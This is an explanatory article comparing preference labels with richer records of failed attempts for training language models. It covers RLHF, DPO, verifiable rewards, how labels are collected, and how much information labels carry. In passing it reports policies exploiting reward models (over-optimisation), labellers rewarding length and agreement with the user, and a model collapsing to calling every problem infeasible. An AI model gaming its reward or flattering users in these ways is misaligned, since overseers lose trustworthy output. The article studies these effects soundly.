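# Training AI on records of failed attempts, compared with good-or-bad preference labels

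## What is a preference label, and what would a record of a failed attempt contain?

A preference label is a person's judgment of which of two answers from a language model is better, or of whether a single answer is good or bad. Chatbot developers collect these labels in bulk and train their models on them. A failure record is a more detailed stored account of an unsuccessful attempt, which includes its steps, where it went wrong, why, or how it was repaired. To find out whether a model learns more from failure records than from labels, we first need to understand how training works and what each contributes to it, and then look at experiments.

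### From predicting text to learning by trial

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or part of a word, given all the text before it. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, developers run the model over trillions of tokens from the web, books and code, and adjust its internal numbers so that the token that came next gets a higher probability.

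A model that has only been pretrained is good at continuing text but poor at answering questions. In *Lecture 1* of an online course on the later stages of training, Lambert gives the example of the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". After pretraining alone, Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. A version with further training gives his name and dates in office, then stops.

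Part of that further training is fine-tuning on examples. People or, more recently, other models write good answers to a range of prompts, and the model learns to reproduce those particular answers through the same next-token method as before.

Reinforcement learning doesn't require example answers. The model, called the policy, writes its own answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Scoring is the hard part, because nobody has a formula for how clear an explanation is or how kind a reply is.

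### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

People can often tell which of two answers is better when they could not have written either. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these judgments into a score. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-step recipe that became standard, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

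They first hired about 40 contractors to write demonstration answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on a set of about 13,000 prompts.

Next came the labels. For 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so one sitting yields many comparisons. On these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, which is a language model altered to output a single number r for an answer instead of a next token. The link between numbers and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

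P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points 95%. Training looks for the scores that make the contractors' actual choices most probable, which means minimising this loss over all the pairs:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it two points below. The larger loss produces a larger correction.

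Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 2*. No value of r therefore means "correct". The labels don't identify correct answers either. Lambert stresses in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

Training can also discard how strongly a labeller preferred an answer. Early labellers at Anthropic marked this on an eight-point scale, but training used only which answer they preferred. Meta included the strength of preference in the loss for Llama 2, then removed it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements. Without it, the label is a choice between two options, which carries at most one bit of information. As Lambert observes in *Lecture 8*, honesty, tone, length and the labeller's taste all go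 into that choice, and nobody can separate them afterwards.

The third step is the reinforcement learning. The policy receives a prompt x and writes an answer y, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy. The objective is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy, starting model)

The second term penalises the policy for drifting away from the starting model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log(policy's probability of the answer / starting model's probability of it). It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to answers that the starting model would hardly ever produce. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy tends to move towards kinds of answers that the reward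 model's training labels didn't cover, where its scores mean little. The score can then rise while the answers get worse, which is called over-optimisation.

A preference label gives the whole answer a single score, regardless of length, so a five-paragraph reply with one bad sentence can receive the same score as a reply that is mediocre throughout.

Training on preference labels nevertheless works. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The test measured human preference, which is also what the labels train for, so it favours this method. Still, any case for richer feedback has to account for how well training on such limited feedback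 works.

### Two shortcuts

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can do without the separate reward model. For any reward r, the policy that maximises the objective above has a known form: take the starting model's probability for each answer, multiply it by e^(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for r gives

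r(x, y) = β log(policy's probability of y / starting model's probability of y) + a term that depends only on x

Bradley-Terry depends only on the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, so the last term cancels. Substituting what is left into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy itself. Each update makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a stronger push where the policy has the pair in the wrong order. This method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), is much simpler to run than RLHF, but it uses exactly the same data, so it also lacks whatever a preference label leaves out.

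The other shortcut removes the human judge. For a maths problem with a known answer, a program can compare the model's final number with the right one. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly documented models, named this "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The method keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a function that gives 10 points for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 84.3% to 87.6%. The 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy, already 93.5%, did not change. Adding the reward model's scores to the check only made the results noisier.

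The Chinese company DeepSeek then used the method at much larger scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training on reasoning tasks with one reward for a correct final answer and another for the required format. It used no learned reward model for whole answers or single steps, because DeepSeek's researchers had seen policies exploit such models during long training. These checks are harder to fool than a reward model, but they give just as little information about a failed attempt, which gets zero points whatever the reason.

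According to Lambert, leading models now go through many rounds of training that mix these methods, and the recipes differ by developer. Verdicts on finished answers are still commonly used.

### One wrong answer, stored five ways

Take a small problem. A price of $80 rises by 25% and is then cut by 25%. What is it now? A solver writes:

1. 25% of $80 is $20.
2. After the rise the price is $100.
3. The 25% cut is $20.
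4. $100 − $20 = $80.

The correct answer is $75. The price is $100 when it is cut, so the cut is $25, but the solver calculated the cut from the old price. Here is what different kinds of feedback would record about this attempt.

| Kind of feedback | What it stores |
|---|---|
| Verdict | "Wrong", or "worse than the solution that ends in $75" |
| Wrong step | Steps 1 and 2 are right; the first error is in step 3 |
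| Diagnosis | The solver took 25% of the old price, $80, when the cut applies to the new one, $100 |
| Repair | Step 3 becomes "25% of $100 is $25", and step 4 becomes "$100 − $25 = $75" |
| Whole path | The four steps, and everything the solver tried and dropped on the way to them |

Other solvers can reach $80 too. One assumes that an equal rise and cut cancel out. Another reads the percentages as dollars and computes 80 + 25 − 25. These different misunderstandings all get the same verdict. A preference label might even be favourable. If a labeller compares the solution above with one that leaves out the cut and stops at $100, they may well choose the $80 solution, and training will then make it more likely.

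Marking step 3 as wrong shows that the first two steps were not at fault, and developers can use such marks to train reward models that score each step. But the mark does not explain the error. The solver may have meant to take 25% of $100 and made an arithmetic mistake, or may have had the wrong price in mind. Step 3 looks the same in both cases, so a reader needs the diagnosis to know which mistake the solver made.

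The diagnosis is also the only entry in the first four rows that applies unchanged to other prices and percentages. The repair fixes this one problem, so a learner has to infer the general rule from it and may instead learn just that the answer is $75. "Critique" usually means a written diagnosis, with or without a repair.

Suppose the solver began with 80 × 1.25 × 0.75 but gave up because the multiplication looked awkward. The solver then guessed that the two changes cancel, and worked through the four steps last to check that guess. The steps agreed with the guess, so the solver stopped. A record of this path would show that the solver abandoned a correct approach, and that the mistake survived because the solver took the agreement of two errors for confirmation. A mark or comment on the finished solution would include neither of these facts.

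Real datasets tend to mix these kinds. *SenseAI* (2026) describes a dataset of experts' corrections to a model's classifications of financial sentiment. Each entry records whether the output was acceptable, the original and corrected classifications, a code for the size of the correction, and the model's written reasoning. An entry therefore contains a verdict, a repair and at least part of a path.

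This is not standard practice, mostly because of the labour involved. Lambert sums up the alternatives to pairwise labels as "richer signal, harder collection". *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) proposes training reward models on people's written critiques, and lists the cost of good critiques first among the practical obstacles.

### Whose failure is it?

"Human records of failure" can mean two things that are easily confused. It can mean a person's description of how a model failed, as when a teacher goes through the model's four steps and writes "wrong price" beside the third. It can also mean a record of a person's own failed attempt, such as a pupil's page for the same problem, including the crossings-out.

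The two pages could contain the same words, but one records the model's errors and the other a pupil's. A model's own attempts are on-policy data, so a comment on them addresses a mistake that the model makes. Lambert considers such data particularly important for RLHF but admits that the need for it is not well documented. A pupil may make a mistake that the model never makes, in which case a warning against it is wasted. Or the pupil may have tried something the model would never have tried, which would make the page more useful than another of the model's own attempts. It isn't clear from reasoning alone which happens more often.

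The best-developed argument for collecting people's failures concerns science. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, begins with scientists' habit of not publishing negative results. By one count that Lee cites, researchers never wrote up about two thirds of the null results in a set of publicly funded experiments. Models trained on the published literature therefore learn mostly from successful experiments.

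Lee sorts failures into three kinds: the method was flawed, a sound experiment found no effect, or it is unclear which of these happened. The $80 problem is an example of a flawed method. It is a poor model for recording sound experiments, because a well-run trial of a drug that doesn't work has no wrong step to mark or correct. A useful record of such a trial would contain the question, the method and the outcome. Lee cites a study in which data on failed chemical reactions improved a language model's predictions, but runs no experiment and acknowledges arguing by analogy from a senior scientist's experience to text in a training set.

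Much of the published research on richer feedback uses neither kind of human record. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) is concerned with scarce human experts but uses a strong language model in their place. In one of its two settings, a small model, Qwen3-8B, writes short stories and Claude Opus 4.1 writes detailed assessments of them. The gap in ability between the two models is meant to resemble the gap between an expert and the model the expert trains. This is a reasonable, cheap way to study how such training works, but it leaves open whether people would write assessments as long, consistent or useful.

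*Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) uses a similar arrangement, in which an expert model critiques smaller student models' attempts at multi-step tasks. The expert also sees material hidden from the students, including the correct actions and the criteria for success. When the researchers repeated the training without this material, the students' success fell by 7.5% on average. Replacing the detailed instructions on how to critique with minimal ones reduced it much less. The expert's critiques were therefore most useful when it could see the answers, which a person reading a model's attempt at an unsolved problem doesn't have.

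## How is human feedback on AI answers collected?

Developers of the best-known language models mostly hire contractors to label answers, through freelancing sites such as Upwork or labelling companies such as Scale AI. A contractor reads a prompt and two or more answers, then picks the best one. Many also give scores, mark particular faults or type comments, but training has mostly used only the choice of best answer.

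### From robot clips to chatbot answers

The modern format comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each lasting one to two seconds, and asked which was better. The contractors had a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They could also call the clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or say they couldn't compare them, in which case the researchers discarded the pair.

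Each answer took a person three to five seconds. With 700 answers per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the task's true score. The Atari games needed 5,500 answers, and the results were more mixed. The researchers estimated that 5,000 answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, not much more than the $25 of computing for a training run.

Text takes longer to judge, and people agree about it less. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), workers saw four summaries of a Reddit post and chose the best. Two workers picked the same summary 46% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random picks. Even two of the researchers agreed only 61% of the time. The researchers attributed the disagreement to the task, because often every summary had some fault and labellers had to decide, for example, whether a false statement was worse than a missing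 point, which reasonable people can disagree about.

A follow-up at OpenAI kept the Reddit posts but supervised the labellers much more closely. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected 64,832 comparisons, each between two summaries. New labellers went through paid training, where they were sometimes told immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the people who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They paid these labellers by the hour, answered their questions in a chat room, and fired the weakest during the project.

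Before seeing the original post, these labellers read each summary and wrote down what they took it to mean, which brought out ambiguities they might have missed after reading the post. Then they compared the two summaries on a nine-point confidence scale. The website also had space for an explanation. But the reward model's loss used only which summary they preferred.

Pairs of labellers agreed 72% of the time and pairs of researchers 73%, where chance is 50%. These figures can be compared with the 2019 ones by subtracting the chance rate and dividing by the largest possible gain over chance, so that random choices score 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. On this scale, agreement between labellers rose from 0.28 in 2019 to 0.44 in 2020, while agreement between researchers stayed just under 0.5. The samples were small and the summaries came from different models, but better supervision seems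 to have raised labellers' agreement only to the researchers' level.

Agreement rose to about 95% when the researchers discussed the comparisons with each other. Some of the increase may be due to politeness, but some probably came from one reader pointing out an error that the other had missed. A preference label doesn't record any of this discussion.

Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from summaries to almost any request. They screened applicants for the labelling work on how well they spotted sensitive text, how closely their rankings matched the researchers' and how they replied to delicate prompts. The labellers first scored each answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it ignored the instruction, made things up or gave harmful advice. They then ranked the answers. The researchers encouraged ties in the instructions but dropped them before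 training the reward model. They also left the scores and yes-or-no answers out of its loss.

Agreement was again about 73%, and it was 77% among a second group of labellers, who hadn't been screened. To save money, the researchers had only one labeller judge most comparisons, so they usually couldn't tell which labels other people would have disputed.

Labels depend on the instructions labellers receive as well as on what the screen shows them. OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests. The same person could therefore prefer one answer during training and the other in the final tests without changing their opinion of either, and the label wouldn't show which instruction they had followed.

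By 2023 the datasets were far larger. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for its models. Annotators wrote a prompt, received answers from two versions of the model, chose one, and marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. Meta collected the comparisons in weekly batches because a reward model trained on an old version's answers may score a new version's answers inaccurately.

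Meta's reward model for helpfulness predicted annotators' choices 80.7% of the time when they graded one answer significantly better, but 54.7% of the time when they graded the difference negligible, which is close to the 50% expected by chance. Annotators working on safety also marked whether each answer was safe. In 35% of those comparisons, both answers were unsafe, so the preferred one was too.

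Developers differ in how they treat weak preferences. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers have published about their methods, Anthropic's 2022 paper on RLHF left out ties and comparisons marked with the weakest level of preference. Stiennon and colleagues had found that uncertain labels were less useful for training the reward model than confident ones, but still worth keeping.

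### Why comparisons won

An earlier version of the 2019 experiment had labellers rate each text from 1 to 10, which can give more information than a choice between texts. But two good labellers could rank the texts in much the same order and still give them different scores. When ratings clustered on a few values, such as 7 and 8, a careless labeller could pass the quality checks by giving only those scores. Ratings also drifted during training as labellers got used to the model's changing output. Comparisons avoid the first problem because a generous labeller and a harsh one can still pick the same text as best.

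Christiano and colleagues also found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, but they report this from experience and give no rates. Their controlled test used a program in place of people. On the robotics tasks, learning from the program's comparisons worked much better than learning from its exact scores, probably because the scores varied so much in size. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better. The case for comparisons over scores therefore rests more on practical problems with scores than on a direct test with human labellers.

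Collecting comparisons also works better than asking people to write good answers. Meta checked 180 examples and found that its fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the ones its annotators had written. It stopped collecting written answers at 27,540 and moved the effort to comparisons. Paying people to write answers makes little sense once the model writes equally good ones, but people can still pick the better of two model answers.

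The last advantage is that the Bradley-Terry formula turns choices directly into a training loss. There is no equally simple method for written criticism, which someone first has to convert into a number, a corrected answer or training text.

### When no answer is correct

One can also argue that a preference would be the right thing to ask for even if explanations were free. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one by ChatGPT, and asks which is better. The question has no correct answer, and there is no wrong step to mark. Developers use preferences in such cases because they want the model to learn readers' taste. Many readers know which poem they like without knowing why, and if they had to give a reason, they might write down whichever one was easiest to put into words.

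People can also compare attempts at behaviour that is hard to define. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in under an hour. It is unclear how to write a formula that rewards a good backflip, but it's easy to see which of two attempts is closer to one.

Lambert, who makes this case, also thinks preferences are a shaky foundation. The usual justification for giving each answer a single score is a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1947. It shows that one number per option can represent a person's preferences if they meet a few conditions. One condition is that the preferences don't run in circles, with A over B, B over C and C over A. Real preferences can run in circles, and they also change over time and depend on how the question is worded. This is a good objection to reducing preferences to one number, but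 a weaker one to asking for them, since a written opinion from the same labeller on the same afternoon would be no more stable.

The bigger difficulty is that few answers are purely matters of taste. A holiday plan can be charming and still send the traveller to a museum on a day when it's closed. If one labeller prefers the plan for its charm and another rejects it because of the museum, they are judging different things.

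### Asking people to explain and repair

The researchers who built the standard recipe suggested alternatives to it early on. The 2019 paper proposed asking labellers to describe what was wrong with a summary or to correct it. It argued that two people who disagree about which fault is worst may still agree that both faults are real. Ouyang and colleagues also suggested collecting edits and critiques. A few large datasets have since collected this kind of feedback, including PRM800K, in which people marked the individual steps of maths solutions, and the HelpSteer series from the chipmaker NVIDIA.

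NVIDIA's first set, *HelpSteer* (2023), still consisted of ratings. About 200 annotators in the US scored answers on several attributes, using written criteria for each level of each attribute. At least two people reviewed each annotation, and 37,120 samples passed the checks. The second set had three to five annotators per task.

*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected written feedback from more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries. Scale AI recruited those who worked in English, and the company Translated recruited those who worked in 13 other languages. Annotators on science and programming tasks needed a relevant degree or work experience. They could look things up online but couldn't use language models.

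Each annotator read two answers to a prompt and wrote 50 to 250 words on each. The comment had to begin by calling the answer not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful, and then explain why. For programming tasks, annotators were encouraged to say whether the code had enough comments and followed good practice. The set covers 81,642 answers, and the average comment has 438 characters, or roughly 75 words. Typing that takes a couple of minutes, on top of the reading and fact-checking, and Christiano's contractors would have labelled dozens of pairs in that time.

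To control quality, the researchers kept the three comments whose verdicts were closest from the three to five on each answer, and dropped the answer if those three were still far apart. When they looked at outliers, such as one annotator who found an answer slightly helpful when four others found it perfect, the outlier tended to be wrong. The rule is a sensible way to remove careless comments, but it will also sometimes remove the most valuable one, from the only person who spotted a subtle mistake.

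A separate group of people then edited the answers to fix the faults described and summarized their changes. The researchers left out answers that most annotators had found perfect and those that most had found unhelpful, which need rewriting from scratch. This left 14,461 edited answers. A language model compared each summary with the comments, and the researchers removed any comments that the editor seemed to have ignored.

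Many early edits were bad because editors disagreed with the comments and changed whatever they thought best. When the researchers checked samples of these disagreements, the commenters were right much more often. The researchers suspect that incentives explain this, because an editor who accepts that a fault is serious has to fix it, while a commenter loses nothing by pointing it out. Bad edits shortened answers by 122 characters on average, since deleting is easier than writing, while good edits lengthened them by 33. Anyone who wants people to fix a model's mistakes will probably face this problem, but it is easier to catch if someone else first describes what is wrong.

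In the terms of the $80 problem, a HelpSteer3 entry can contain a verdict, a diagnosis and a repair, but not the path that led to the answer. HelpSteer3 also shows that people can find plenty to explain in open-ended tasks, which have no single correct answer. A bare verdict is least informative for very long answers, but the dataset excludes prompts that called for more than 2,000 words, because longer texts need more effort from annotators than their contracts covered.

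### Collection in 2026

*Preference Data*, Lambert's chapter in the textbook on RLHF, describes how developers buy labels today. A smaller contract costs around $500,000 and runs for about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Buyer and vendor spend the first weeks refining the instructions, and the buyer often throws away much of the data delivered in that time. By the fourth or fifth week, the labels should be visibly improving the model. Developers have to book annotators for mathematics and programming weeks ahead. Lambert estimates that millions of dollars' worth of such data is probably never used in a final model.

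Members of the public also compare answers without pay. On the website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor types a question, reads replies from two models and votes. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in roughly the first nine months. The site uses the votes mainly to rank models. Chatbots also have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which give developers ratings of single answers rather than comparisons.

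Many teams now skip human labellers and ask a language model which answer is better. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, lists one public set with roughly a million AI-generated preferences, not far short of the number that Meta bought from people for Llama 2. A model can also add a paragraph of reasons at little cost, whereas a person needs seconds to choose an answer but minutes to write a critique. Cost is therefore no longer a good reason to collect comparisons without explanations, although it remains to be seen whether the model's explanations are right.

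Some preference labels don't require human judgment. A developer can pair a correct solution to a maths problem with an incorrect one and label the correct one as preferred. Or the developer can ask a model for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, and then for the same poem without that condition. A program can check the letters, so no person has to label the pair. Lambert reports that in such narrow areas these pairs can work better than judgments of quality. Training with verifiable rewards doesn't need pairs. Much of the remaining human work has moved to writing prompts and to tasks at the edge of what models can do.

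A rubric is a list of criteria for marking an answer, and one written by experts falls between a check and an opinion. Stiennon and colleagues gave their labellers a general rubric for rating summaries, which capped the accuracy score at 5 out of 7 if the summary made any statement, however small, that wasn't in the post. In the newer form, a specialist writes a separate rubric for each prompt, and a language model checks answers against it. For a question about chest pain, a doctor might require the answer to mention calling an ambulance and to ask about other symptoms.

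A preference label applies only to the two answers the labeller saw, whereas a rubric can be used to grade any number of answers, including those from future models. A rubric can also show which requirement an answer missed. But the expert writes it without seeing the attempt, so it can't show how the model went wrong and doesn't cover mistakes the expert didn't anticipate.

### What developers disclose

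Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process. As of 2026, no openly released model comes with both its full human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. This is partly because vendors' standard contract terms often forbid buyers from publishing what they make with the data. The largest recent public sets are NVIDIA's, including *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a companion to the written comments.

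Outsiders don't know what share of the preferences behind today's leading models comes from people rather than other models. They also rarely see the instructions given to labellers. OpenAI published its full instructions for InstructGPT's labellers in 2022 but later took them down, and Lambert hosts a recovered copy. Some developers publish descriptions of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, but outsiders can't check whether the labels followed these descriptions or whether the models learned the described behaviour from the labels.

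Anthropic's early labelling screen, like OpenAI's, had space for labellers to add notes to their choice. If developers have kept collecting such notes, they may already have many human comments on their models' failures, but outsiders can't tell how many exist or whether anyone trains on them.

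## How much does a good-or-bad label on a final answer tell the learner?

A preference label carries at most one bit of information, however long the answers being compared are and however carefully the annotator read them. In information theory, a bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. Most labels carry less than one bit, because annotators make mistakes and some verdicts are easy to predict.

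### Counting the bits

An outcome that had probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a surprising outcome carries more than an expected one. A verdict has two possible outcomes, and the average over both is its entropy:

H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

This equals 1 bit when p is 0.5 and less for every other p.

Labelling mistakes reduce how much a label tells the learner. Suppose one of two answers is better, and each labeller independently picks it 84% of the time. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73, about the agreement rate OpenAI measured among its labellers. Each label then provides 1 − H(0.84) ≈ 0.37 bit of information about which answer is better.

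The figure of 0.37 bit assumes that all pairs are equally hard. Annotators who are always right on 46% of pairs and guess on the rest would also agree 73% of the time. Their labels would carry 0.46 bit on average if the learner could tell the easy pairs from the hard ones, and 0.16 bit if it couldn't. So 0.37 is a reasonable middle estimate.

A ranking of several answers carries less than one bit of information per pair. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a ranking of nine carries at most log₂(362,880) ≈ 18.5 bits. Spread over its 36 pairs, that is about half a bit each, even if the labeller makes no mistakes.

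Pass-or-fail verdicts have a different weakness, which is that they carry little information when success is rare. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, each verdict carries an average of H(0.001) ≈ 0.011 bit. The one success carries about 10 bits, but each of the 999 failures carries only about 0.0014 bit because failure was almost certain.

Suppose a failed attempt has 20 steps, and the first error is equally likely to be in any of them. Identifying that step gives the learner log₂(20) ≈ 4.3 bits, nearly 400 times as much as the verdict did. If half of all first errors fall on one difficult step and the rest are spread evenly, this drops to 3.1 bits, and mistakes by the person marking the steps would lower it further.

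Pretraining, by contrast, gives the model something to learn at every token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* roughly estimates that GPT-4 can store about 3 bits per token of its training data, close to what it would need to absorb all the information there. In reinforcement learning, one attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and receive a single good-or-bad label. The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from this contrast and calls reinforcement learning's success puzzling.

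### One score for every step

Reinforcement learning also has to work out which parts of an attempt earned the verdict. This problem is called credit assignment, and the standard methods deal with it crudely. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, give a simplified formula for a widely used method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each attempt, training tries to increase

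A × (sum over all tokens of log(policy's probability of that token))

The advantage, A, is positive if the attempt scored above the average for a group of attempts at the same problem, and negative if it scored below. Every token in the attempt gets the same A.

In the $80 problem, a failing verdict therefore makes all four steps less likely, including the two correct ones. Training on more attempts partly corrects this, because the correct steps also appear in successful attempts, where training makes them more likely again, while the mistake of taking the cut from the old price appears mostly in failures. But the model needs many attempts to distinguish this difference from chance.

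Repeated attempts help less when wrong reasoning leads to a right answer. Suppose a solver correctly raises the price from $80 to $100, then reads the 25% discount as $25 off. The answer, $75, is correct, so training makes the misreading more likely. With an original price of $200, the same solver would answer $225 instead of $187.50. More attempts at the $80 problem would only reinforce the misreading, so training has to include other prices to expose it.

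Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* points out that credit assignment is a separate problem from the shortage of information. Even a score for every step would show where the mistake was without explaining it.

### When success is rare

GRPO compares attempts within a group, so a group in which every attempt fails has no differences to learn from. With eight attempts per problem and a success rate of 1 in 1,000, about 99.2% of groups contain only failures. At a success rate of 50%, only 0.8% of groups contain all failures or all successes.

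Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, analysed how rare success affects the gradient, the list of adjustments that training makes to the model's parameters. The core of the argument fits a simple case in which success scores 1 and failure 0. Failures then contribute nothing. If ε is the success rate and m is the average push that a successful attempt gives to one parameter, the average push over all attempts is ε × m. Individual attempts vary around this average by roughly √ε × s, where s is the typical size of a successful attempt's push in either direction. Dividing one by the other gives

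signal-to-noise ratio ≈ √ε × (m / s)

Since m can't be larger than s, the ratio is at most about √ε, or 0.03 for a success rate of 1 in 1,000. Averaging over n attempts multiplies the ratio by √n, so the model needs about 1/ε attempts, here 1,000, before the signal is as large as the noise for even one parameter.

Song and colleagues add that successful attempts may all change the model in much the same few ways, so training on them hardly affects other things it needs to learn. Their proof uses a simplified model and only attempts made before training, so it best describes the start of training. They also saw that a model trained on scores alone could end up repeating a stock response, such as calling every problem infeasible, and that written feedback helped it stop.

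Developers can reduce the problem by choosing tasks of medium difficulty, or by making tasks easier or harder. Zhu and colleagues adjusted the difficulty using the model's own earlier attempts. On tasks the model mostly failed, they started new attempts partway through a successful one, and on tasks it mostly solved, partway through a failed one. They trained the model only on the newly written part. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, a 14-billion-parameter model matched the ordinary method's best score after 170 training steps instead of 300. Its own best score was slightly higher, 29.5% against 27.4%. But this approach needs at least one successful attempt to start from, so it doesn't work on problems the model never solves.

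Preference labels can be used even when both attempts failed and nobody has a correct solution, because a labeller can reward whichever attempt got further. Training on that label may then make a wrong answer more likely.

### Why a few bits can be enough

The number of bits in a signal limits how many alternatives it can distinguish, but not how much the choice between them matters. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives the example of training a model several times and keeping one run. Choosing among eight runs conveys at most three bits, yet the chosen run may score far higher than the others.

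A signal can also have more bits without being much more useful. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared a pass-or-fail reward for programs with a graded one based on the share of tests passed. The graded reward sped up early learning. By the end, it gave a slightly higher success rate on a single try, but the pass-or-fail reward did better when the model had many tries at each task. Models trained with the two rewards solved almost the same training tasks.

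Stanford AI Lab's example from drug design suggests why a finer score may not help. One molecule scores 5.037 and another 4.236, which is far more precise than "better" or "worse". But a learner can't tell from these scores that the higher-scoring molecule binds more weakly to its target, or that it does so because it lacks a chemical group called a basic amine. With that explanation, which might take only a few bits to state, a chemist could try adding the amine in the next experiment.

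If each of Meta's 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 carried 0.37 bit, together they held about 520,000 bits, or 65 kilobytes. That is tiny compared with a model's billions of parameters, but the model doesn't have to learn English or arithmetic from the labels. Pretraining has already taught it to write both curt and courteous replies, and the labels only have to change how often it writes each kind. This would explain how preference labels could improve InstructGPT so much. It also suggests that labels should help least on problems for which the model has no good approach to select.

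The total is also an upper limit, because labels that repeat the same lesson add little. More labels average out random mistakes, but they don't remove a bias that most annotators share.

### What else annotators reward

Length, formatting and agreement with the user can all sway a label. Chen, Zheng and Zhu measured several of these influences in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), using PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. Participants first said how much they cared about seven qualities, including factuality and helpfulness, then rated up to four answers to the same prompt on a scale from 1 to 100.

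Of the twelve features that Chen and colleagues measured, length had the strongest link with ratings, although nobody asked the raters about it. After adjusting for differences between prompts and between models, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with ratings 5.6 points higher, compared with 3.7 points for relevance to the prompt, as measured by a program, and 1.9 points for lists and headings.

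Half the answers had 57 words or fewer, so people who chose a longer one may well have been rewarding extra information rather than padding. When participants compared two answers from the same model later in a conversation, the effect of length was only 1.8 points. Longer answers seemed more factual to the people who chose them, but the facts weren't checked in the study, so we can't tell whether those people were right.

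Chen and colleagues cite studies of other biases. In one, people judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were. In another, people preferred answers that agreed with the user. The strength of these preferences depends on who is labelling. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that annotators favoured wordier answers in all three human datasets it compared, but politer ones in only two.

Some associations come from the choice of prompts rather than from annotators' preferences. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers that emphasised sustainability did much worse, although most of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. After reading examples, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) concluded in *What's In My Human Feedback?* that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model trained on the labels could still learn to penalise sustainability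 in general, even when a user asks about recycling.

### Recovering reasons from existing labels

Patterns across thousands of labels can help narrow down which differences between answers decided the choices, which a single label can't show. Movva and colleagues developed a way to find these patterns without listing suspected biases in advance. Their method converts each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to describe these differences with 32 features, about four of which apply to any one pair. A language model names each feature based on example pairs, with names such as "uses emojis". A statistical model then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, after allowing for length.

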